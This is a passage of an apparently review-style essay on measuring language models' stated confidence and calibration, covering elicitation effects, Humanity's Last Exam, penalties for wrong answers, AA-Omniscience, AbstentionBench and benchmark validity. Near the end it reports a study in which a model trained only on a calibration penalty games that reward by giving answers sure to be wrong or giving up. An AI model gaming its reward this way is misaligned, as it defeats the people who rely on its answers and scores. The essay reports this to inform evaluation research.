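For machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between stated and internal confidence in individual words. Yet stated confidence detected errors about as well as internal confidence, or better, depending on the model. Disagreement between the two therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

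### How elicitation changes the figure

In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, Xia (2026) found that confidence estimates often change with the prompt and often stay the same when the answer's meaning changes. If stated confidence came only from a model's knowledge of its own ability, rewording the prompt should hardly affect it. Xia also traced stated confidence back to training text. The results suggest that models may pick up general ways of sounding certain rather than learn when certainty is justified.

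Personas have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while accuracy stayed the same. The models were less overconfident when the researchers asked for confidence first and the answer separately.

The answer format can matter even more. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models the same factual questions twice, first with no options and then with four: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors).

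| GPT-4o | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no options | 35% | 0.450 |
| SimpleQA, four options | 73% | 0.037 |
| TriviaQA, no options | 90% | 0.071 |
| TriviaQA, four options | 96% | 0.083 |

Chhikara took the idea from psychology, where considering alternatives can reduce people's overconfidence. But on SimpleQA, the options mainly made the questions easier. If nearly all of GPT-4o's original calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 80% without options and between 70% and 77% with them. Accuracy rose by 38 points, so the model became well calibrated with little change in its confidence. ConfidenceBench always supplies four options, so its results could make models look much better calibrated than they are when people ask similar questions without options.

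Models also tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on SST-2, a test of whether sentences are positive or negative, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. An engineer who wanted people to check the least certain fifth of the answers might find that no cut-off selects a fifth, because any cut-off includes either all the 95% answers or none of them.

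This habit can also distort comparisons between methods. Analysts often plot accuracy as they discard more low-confidence answers, but a few repeated confidence values leave large gaps between the points. Consistency, which measures agreement between repeated answers, ranked best or worst depending on how Merdjanovska and colleagues filled those gaps. They got finer confidence scores without extra computation by weighting each digit the model might write by the probability the model assigned to it.

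### Confidence in one answer or in many attempts

Even a precise figure can refer to two different things. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one response from the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of attempts it would get right if someone asked it again and again. They call agreement with the first "response calibration" and agreement with the second "capability calibration". (This is not the Yang team that compared calibration rankings.)

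Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts. Then 60% is a perfect estimate of its expected accuracy, but a perfect judge of a finished answer would state 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. Let μ be the expected accuracy and s the confidence the model states before answering. By the algebra used earlier to explain why the Brier score rewards honesty, the expected penalty on a single response is (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The first term measures the error in capability calibration, and the second comes from the luck of a single attempt. In this example, the average penalty for stating 60% is 0.24 when the tester scores one response and zero when the tester compares it with μ.

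Yang and colleagues estimated μ by having three small open models answer each question in seven datasets 100 times, then compared the results with each model's stated chance of answering correctly. Their baseline is a random number between 0 and 1, which is too easy to beat. Always stating 50% would score better by 1/12, or 0.083, on every dataset. gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence beat this stricter baseline, which is not in the paper, on all seven datasets, but Qwen3-8B's and Olmo-3-7B's beat it on only three each. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, while a constant 50% would have scored 0.228 (lower is better).

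A system that chooses a model before any answer exists needs an estimate of expected accuracy, while someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer needs an estimate of whether that answer is correct. Moran and Whiting asked whether a model could answer, which concerns expected accuracy, but checked it against a single answer. They kept randomness to a minimum, so the difference is probably small in their study. In ordinary use, with more randomness, a good result on one kind of confidence doesn't show that a model would do well on the other.

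### Does it matter where the number comes from?

One reply to the doubts about self-knowledge is that the reliability of stated confidence matters whatever produces it, because users and routing systems act on it. They often have no alternative because many companies don't reveal internal probabilities, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) points out.

For many practical claims, this reply is right. If a model is correct on 90% of the X-rays where it states 90%, a hospital can use that figure to decide which ones to recheck, even if the model merely recognises X-rays that are easy for every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's severe overconfidence on ConfidenceBench can mislead users whatever its cause. Confidence that only reflects how hard a question is for models in general is also enough for a system that passes hard questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. In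 one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b solved more mathematics problems when a fixed total number of attempts was divided according to its stated confidence than when the attempts were divided equally.

The reply doesn't justify systems that send each question to whichever model reports the most confidence. Those systems depend on identifying which model is better on each question, and Moran and Whiting found that yes-or-no self-assessments carry almost no information about that. Such a system would tend to choose the model with the lowest cut-off for saying yes. Percentages might work better, but showing that would require comparing models on the same questions.

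The reply also does not support the claim that a model with a good calibration score knows its own limits, since C and D would both score perfectly. It supports only the score that the tester measured, so a hospital that rewords the prompt, adds a persona or removes the answer options has to check the model's calibration again.

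## Humanity's Last Exam and penalties for wrong answers: measuring confidence inside a capability test

Few developers will recheck a model's calibration for every new prompt and task, and they don't have to publish what they find. Testers can measure confidence inside the capability tests that developers already care about, instead of in a separate test. They can ask for a confidence figure with each answer, as Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) does, or score a wrong answer lower than no answer.

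### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. One question is how many paired tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The model gives its confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answers.

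Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers selected the final set from those. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' low scores are partly by design.

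Like the selection of trivia questions in psychology, this filter can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident, because it removes questions the model answered correctly and keeps those it confidently got wrong. The effect will be smaller for a newer model that wasn't used in the filter, but that model may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise their uncertainty on such hard questions. That is reasonable for the hummingbird question, which is plainly obscure, but less reasonable for a question that looks routine and contains a trap.

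Low accuracy also leaves much more room for overconfidence than for underconfidence. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, so its mean confidence could be at most 2.7 points too low but as much as 97.3 points too high. Its RMS calibration error was 89 points, so its mean confidence must have been between about 75% and 92%. If it had stated 3% confidence on every question, its error would have been close to zero.

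### Ten times the accuracy, half the calibration error

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. The table combines the launch results with later figures from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The model names for February 2026 come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error of a model that gives every answer 100% confidence.

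| | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1, at launch | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Pro, February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Second-highest entry, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Highest entry, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

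Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but if both models had always claimed 100% confidence, the difference in accuracy alone would have lowered the error by 43 points. These results don't show that Gemini judges its answers better. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better than they would have by always claiming 100%, and the second-highest entry did far better.

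Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 also shared the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, where their ECEs were below 9 points. Their good calibration there did not carry over to these much harder questions. An RMS error of 46 points implies an ECE of at least 21 points (0.46² = 0.21), so the extra weight RMS error gives to large misses can't alone explain the difference.

The calibration figures also contain information that accuracy doesn't. Five leaderboard entries have accuracies between 19% and 22%, but their calibration errors are 34, 39, 44, 65 and 72.

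Including a confidence measure in a famous test doesn't ensure that people use it or report it for every model. Scale Labs describes calibration error as an important metric but ranks models by accuracy. The second and third entries differ by only 0.06 points in accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The third is Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of published scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place, has no calibration error listed.

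Mistakes in the answer key make both figures less reliable. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the HLE team partly replicated this finding. The filter probably made the problem worse, because when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter.

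Such mistakes lower accuracy and increase apparent overconfidence by the same amount. If a model states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but a tenth of the key is wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 54% and it looks overconfident by 6 points. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, reports that faulty questions bias both accuracy and calibration. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create HLE, continually corrects another version, HLE-Rolling. The September 2026 release of HLE-Rolling also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original's.

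### Why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main score

As long as the ranking depends on accuracy, a model gains by guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0, so declining to answer is never the best choice.

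"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including HLE, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a programming test. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding separate hallucination tests would change this. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure lowers its score on most major benchmarks, and a good result on one hallucination test may not make up for that. A separate test can help with a fault such as starting too many replies with "Certainly", because a developer can measure the habit and train the model out of it without lowering any other score. They conclude that the major benchmarks have to stop rewarding guesses.

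One objection is that hallucinations will disappear as models become more accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size. (Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.)

### A threshold of 75%

The proposal is to state a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

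p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The expected score from answering is zero when p is 75%, so answering helps only when p is higher. At 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6.

Over a whole test, the penalty can make guessing lower a model's score instead of raising it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 30% chance on each of another 40. The table shows the expected results of two strategies.

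| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69% | −24 |
| Abstain on the 40 harder questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | +48 |

The model knows the same amount in both rows. Accuracy rewards the first strategy and the penalised score rewards the second.

A single threshold gives less information than a percentage does, because a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest repeating the test at several thresholds to see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

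### Does stating the penalty help?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, includes an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they did not.

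This safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, however, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer's decision to adopt the safeguard would therefore depend on which of the two measures they used.

Stating the 1-point penalty in the question also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 with no safeguard. But when the question stated a 75% threshold, equivalent to a 3-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. Each would have scored higher by never answering, so they were still badly overconfident even when told the rule.

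Kalai and colleagues report that once the rule is stated, the safeguard improves scores at every penalty, including zero. This slightly overstates the result, because when there was no penalty, the instructions told the model always to answer, so it chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows which behaviour each score rewards, but it doesn't establish the proposal's main claim that developers would train their models differently if the major benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify a threshold. A model that abstains sensibly when told the penalty might still guess in an ordinary conversation.

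### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a large test around a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 factual questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A typical question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly right answer or an abstention earns 0. The Omniscience Index is the average score per question multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

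A 1-point penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is vaguer than a stated threshold. A model could reasonably take "confident" to mean 90%, but it would then give up an expected 0.4 points each time it abstained with a 70% chance of being right.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers more often than Grok 4 when it didn't know. Calculated from the published rates, GPT-5's index was about −10 and Grok 4's was about 0.

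Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate". They take the questions a model did not get right and calculate the share on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or giving a partly right one. A low rate does not mean that the answers a model gives are more likely to be right. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Jackson and colleagues describe as more reliable than similarly accurate models. Haiku's accuracy was 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions (0.26 × 84%). It abstained much more often than GPT-5, but leaving aside partly right answers, about 42% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5.

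For newer models, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5. If these second-hand figures are right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and its index would be about 20, some 30 points above GPT-5's. Because its hallucination rate was slightly higher than GPT-5's, all of that improvement would have come from knowing more rather than from greater caution.

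Artificial Analysis also publishes a general Intelligence Index. When AA-Omniscience appeared in late 2025, that index combined ten other tests, including HLE, and left AA-Omniscience out. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on that index without reducing its confident errors on AA-Omniscience. Some models with strong general scores, such as MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, did poorly on the Omniscience Index. The company has since revised the Intelligence Index, so the current version may differ.

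### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

A separate test can also reveal a side effect of training that capability scores miss. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some had no known answer, some left out necessary information, and others rested on false premises. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training concentrates on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

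A follow-up from the same year, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't, and proposes a method to reduce this failure. These results fit the argument about incentives, since rewarding only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to learn to abstain, but they don't prove that this is the cause.

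The results are consistent with the better calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval. The LifeEval prompt makes the uncertainty plain, while in AbstentionBench the model has to detect unprompted that the question has no definite answer. A model can become better at stating probabilities and worse at detecting when it shouldn't answer. All the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% may not apply to current ones.

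### Building confidence in or testing it separately

The strongest argument for building a penalty for wrong answers into a major benchmark is that it affects the scores developers compete on. Developers can more easily ignore a separate test, and the developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined left out confidence. Listing calibration error next to accuracy, as HLE does, doesn't seem to be enough either, because a lucky guess still counts as much toward the ranking as a well-founded answer.

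The drawback is that a penalised score mixes knowledge with caution. A short calculation, which is not in the papers by Kalai and colleagues, shows how. They point out that a penalty is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose a tester uses every threshold t from 0 to 1 equally, and the model answers whenever its confidence p is above t. Abstaining at the thresholds above p contributes (1 − p²)/2 to its average score on a question. If its answer is right, it also earns 1 point at each threshold below p, which adds p. Averaged over all the questions, this comes to:

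Average score = (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2

So accuracy counts twice, directly and through the Brier score, which tends to improve with accuracy. On the ConfidenceBench figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would get a combined score of 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.6 would get 0.83. Their Brier scores are equal, so Gemini's lead would come entirely from its higher accuracy. A reader who saw only the combined score couldn't tell that Claude had the higher skill score.

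A separate test like ConfidenceBench makes it easier to see whether a model's confidence has changed, provided the test reports more than a Brier score.

The size of the penalty also affects the ranking. AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. If the penalty were half a point and the models gave the same answers, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5. A hospital and a trivia app would reasonably choose different penalties. If major benchmarks published how many answers were right, wrong and withheld, each could calculate scores using its own penalty, and a developer who made a model more cautious could show that the drop in accuracy came with fewer errors.

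## How a benchmark's claims are judged

Anyone who publishes a confidence score also makes a claim about what it means, whether the score comes from a separate test or from a penalty within a larger test. Psychologists have studied how to check such claims since the 1950s, and researchers who study language-model benchmarks have recently started using their methods.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

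Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark creators support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, an expert recorded what its creators wanted to measure, where the questions came from, how answers were scored and what the creators claimed.

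| What the creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some questions to cover a planned range | 55.2% |
| Drew at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures the property | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned properties whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness", so the first figure is less reassuring than it looks. About 39% of the benchmarks also took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get.

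These percentages are approximate because most papers had a single reviewer. For the 46 that had two, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which on a yes-or-no question means agreeing about 76% of the time. The 16% for statistics may also be too high. When Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they note under this heading that it reports standard deviations over several runs. ConfidenceBench also reports these, but they don't show how much scores would vary with a different set of questions.

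The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the property, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for questions leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the test measures what they say it does. ConfidenceBench does well on several of these. Its questions are new, it breaks down the errors by category, and it explains why reliable confidence would be useful.

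The benchmark's definition of calibration is weaker. Moran and Whiting point out that researchers use the word in two senses: that stated confidence matches the share of right answers, or that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A forecaster that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated in the first sense, even though its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score "best-calibrated", but that score combines both senses with accuracy. By expected calibration error (ECE), GPT-5 Standard would have been slightly better calibrated than any other model. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to score the parts of a property separately.

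They also warn that a strict answer format can test a model's ability to follow instructions, and suggest allowing retries. ConfidenceBench prompts models to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, so a retry would help distinguish a formatting error from real doubt.

### Four kinds of evidence

The review records what benchmark creators do, but it doesn't test whether following the recommendations makes benchmarks measure anything better. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence psychologists would ask for. Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Researchers can't measure depression directly, so they have to show indirectly that the questionnaire measures it.

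Content evidence shows that the questions cover the whole property. One study compared the depression questionnaire with nine official criteria and found that it covered six well, two partly and one, agitation, not at all. The equivalent list for a confidence benchmark would contain the ways a model can be confidently wrong. ConfidenceBench covers faulty recall, calculation errors, mistakes about physical scenes and facts unavailable to the model. It has no category for false premises or questions with several right answers, both of which caused problems in other tests, and it has no long written replies.

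Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measures of the same property. A model that scores well on ConfidenceBench should also do well on other confidence tests with different questions and answer formats. In the LifeEval study, however, model rankings by ECE on six other question sets had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Discriminant evidence shows that a benchmark's score doesn't simply follow something other than what it is meant to measure. Scores on ConfidenceBench could reflect accuracy, since the Brier scores follow it closely. They could also reflect a model's policy on quoting copyrighted books, which determined how some models responded to the word-lookup questions.

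Criterion evidence links the score to an outcome that matters outside the test. For the depression questionnaire, that could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For a confidence benchmark, it could be the number of harmful errors that remain when a system hands low-confidence answers to a person.

The invented Models A and B show how such a check could turn out. Model A has one error among its five answers at 90% and two among its five at 50%, while Model B has three errors among ten answers at 70%. If a person has time to check five answers from each model and corrects every error found, checking Model A's five least confident answers leaves one error. Model B's answers all have the same confidence, so the person has no basis for choosing which to check, and 1.5 errors remain on average. Model A is therefore better for this use, as AUROC predicts, whereas ECE ranks Model B first and the Brier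 score ties them.

The best score to use depends on how the system chooses answers for review. If Model A stated 99% and 85% instead of 90% and 50%, a person who checked the five least confident answers would still catch two errors. But a system that sent only answers below 80% for review would send none, and all three errors would remain. With a fixed amount of checking, only the order of the confidence figures matters, while a fixed cut-off also requires them to be roughly calibrated.

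ffrench-Constant and colleagues give human review as one reason for their benchmark, but they don't test whether its score predicts how well review works. A convincing test would need many models on the same real task. The score would also have to predict the remaining errors better than accuracy alone does, because a more accurate model tends to leave fewer errors whatever its confidence.

### A criterion test in medicine

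Alaa and colleagues ran a test of this kind on MedQA, a benchmark made from US medical licensing questions. They matched each question to ten real patient notes in which the doctor's plan involved the same drug or diagnosis, then compared seven models' accuracy on the questions and the notes. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases, while Llama 3 got 54% and 48%. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real cases, so its 28% may understate what it knows. The correlation between exam and real-case accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is weak with or without GPT-4 (about −0.06 with it and 0.18 without it).

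Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on the exam is little evidence of how a model will do on similar real cases, but their figures show a stronger link for some models. PMY MedLlama got 45% right on cases matched to exam questions it had answered correctly. Its overall figure was 36%, so it must have got only about 9% right on the other cases. GPT-4 got 29% right on the first group and about 26% on the second. The exam was therefore a fair guide to which cases PMY MedLlama could handle, although it did not show which model was best. A confidence benchmark might likewise identify the kinds of question on which a model is overconfident and still rank the models wrongly.

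Psychologists once treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate. Many now follow Samuel Messick, who argued in 1989 that all such evidence bears on whether a particular interpretation of a score is justified. On this view, a test's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted, so ConfidenceBench could be valid for detecting severe overconfidence but not for predicting a hospital's error rate.

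### A statistical model or a network of expectations

Kearns (2025), who also co-wrote the benchmark review, tries to measure validity in an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Factor analysis, one existing method, tends to find one dominant ability behind the scores, but this mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better on most tests. Another method condenses a model's scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict its results on other tests. It ignores measurement error, so those numbers fit the original tests too closely.

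Kearns combines the two methods. In simplified form, the combined model is:

Ability = effect of model size + remainder

Score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

After adjusting for complexity, this model fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, better than factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on new tests better than the other method.

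A researcher could add confidence scores to such a statistical model. If scores on different confidence tests still correlated after controlling for the language models' size and the abilities behind accuracy, that would be good evidence of a separate property. ConfidenceBench can't provide this evidence yet, because it covers only 15 language models and their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

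Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, starts from theory. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between properties, and these relations give each property its meaning. For example, psychologists expect reasoning to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down such expectations before they build any test, check whether the scores correlate as predicted, and then resolve any conflicts between the expectations and the scores.

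The two proposals differ in where they start and how they treat a dominant common factor. Kearns estimates the abilities from patterns in the scores and treats the dominant factor as a problem to remove. Freiesleben warns against building tests before the theory, and he starts from a theory of human intelligence in which a general factor explains why abilities correlate. If larger models both know more and judge themselves better, Kearns's method would attribute part of that link to size, while a network could include it as an expected relation.

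Freiesleben also objects to starting with Messick's approach, which Alaa and colleagues present as the modern view, because researchers who use it judge which conclusions a score supports without first settling what the score measures. This objection is weak for calibration in the strict sense, because agreement between confidence and accuracy is exactly defined, but it is stronger for the vaguer claim that a model knows its own limits.

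When scores and theory conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. The weak correlations in the LifeEval study may be an exception. A model's usual level of confidence carried over between tests better than its calibration did, so the theory that each model has a stable level of calibration may be wrong.

### Private questions

Published test questions may end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can give it with high confidence and be right, so a leak improves accuracy and calibration together and looks like real progress. Heavy use of a benchmark has a similar effect, because developers keep the methods that happen to suit it. Bean and colleagues warn that leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith, and recommend holding some questions back and testing for leaks.

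All but a few of ConfidenceBench's questions are private. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran the test by sending about 9,000 requests to commercial services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so those companies have received the questions, though not the answer key. Whether future models could learn from the questions depends on how the companies handle such data.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents outside checking. Kearns notes that public benchmarks let others reproduce and verify results. With ConfidenceBench, nobody outside the team can find out whether the options in the unknowable questions give away the answers, or why the human tester's category scores don't match the overall score. FutureHouse could estimate the share of wrong answers in the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions.

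One compromise is to publish a random quarter of the questions and keep the rest private. If a later model does much better on the public part, the public questions probably leaked into its training data. With only 200 questions, however, this check would be crude. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between 50 public and 150 private questions is √(0.1875/50 + 0.1875/150), or about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be luck.

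Alaa and colleagues suggest another arrangement for medicine, in which the benchmark stays public and hospitals compare it with their own records, reporting only how well it predicted real results. A hospital could check a confidence benchmark this way without releasing patient data.

### Training for a better score

Developers can also improve a calibration score by training for it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. From the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they subtracted the Brier penalty:

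Reward = y − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence and y is the outcome, as in the Brier score. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

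| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six new datasets, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six new datasets, with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, calibration improved greatly while accuracy hardly changed. This is good discriminant evidence because it shows that a calibration score can change without a change in accuracy. The improvement in calibration also benefits users, even without a gain in accuracy.

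The gain shrank on the new datasets but didn't disappear. The model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but its confidence was off by about 21 points on average (an ECE of about 0.21). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks is often still high. Their baseline, a model trained with the usual reward, was also easy to improve on, because its ECE equals 100% minus its accuracy on both HotpotQA and the new datasets, which is what a model would get by always claiming to be certain. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on the new datasets, with an ECE of 0.24.

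Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked two models each training question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They then taught each model to state the accuracy that usually went with that level of agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini, ECE fell by an average of 0.57 on new questions from the training subjects, with no significant change in accuracy. The gains were smaller in new subjects such as medicine and law.

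Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to state its confidence in one answer did not reliably improve this choice, and training on the choice did not reliably improve stated confidence. Better self-knowledge should have helped with both, so part of each gain was probably specific to the task the model had practised. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains. If a developer trained only on questions in ConfidenceBench's format, a better score might not carry over to other ways of asking about confidence.

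Rewarding a model only for calibration can make it far less accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only the Brier penalty. It got 0.03% of easy mathematics problems right, compared with 95% under the usual reward. The penalty is zero for a wrong answer given with 0% confidence, so the model could minimize its penalty by giving answers that were sure to be wrong or by giving up.

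Even with a reward for right answers, the penalty can be too heavy. When Tan and colleagues doubled it, the expected reward became q − 2q(1 − q), which is negative for any question the model is less than 50% likely to get right. Accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. A model trained on the penalty alone could rank very well by Brier score while getting almost nothing right, which is another reason to report accuracy next to the score.

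### What a confidence benchmark should publish

Bean and colleagues suggest that creators attach their completed checklist to the paper and explain any item they skip. A narrow confidence benchmark should publish at least:

- a definition of the property, with separate scores for calibration and for telling right answers from wrong ones;
- how the writer chose the questions, and which kinds of ordinary question are missing;
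- the full prompt, the results with and without refusals, and the results for at least one other wording or answer format;
- the accuracy of each model, and the score of a constant forecaster with the same accuracy;
- intervals that allow for the choice of questions, and paired tests for any claim that one model beats another;
- each model's confidence and result on every numbered question, even if the questions stay private;
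- a random sample of the questions, and an outside reviewer's check of the rest;
- a comparison with another confidence test, and a count of the errors that remain after people review low-confidence answers.
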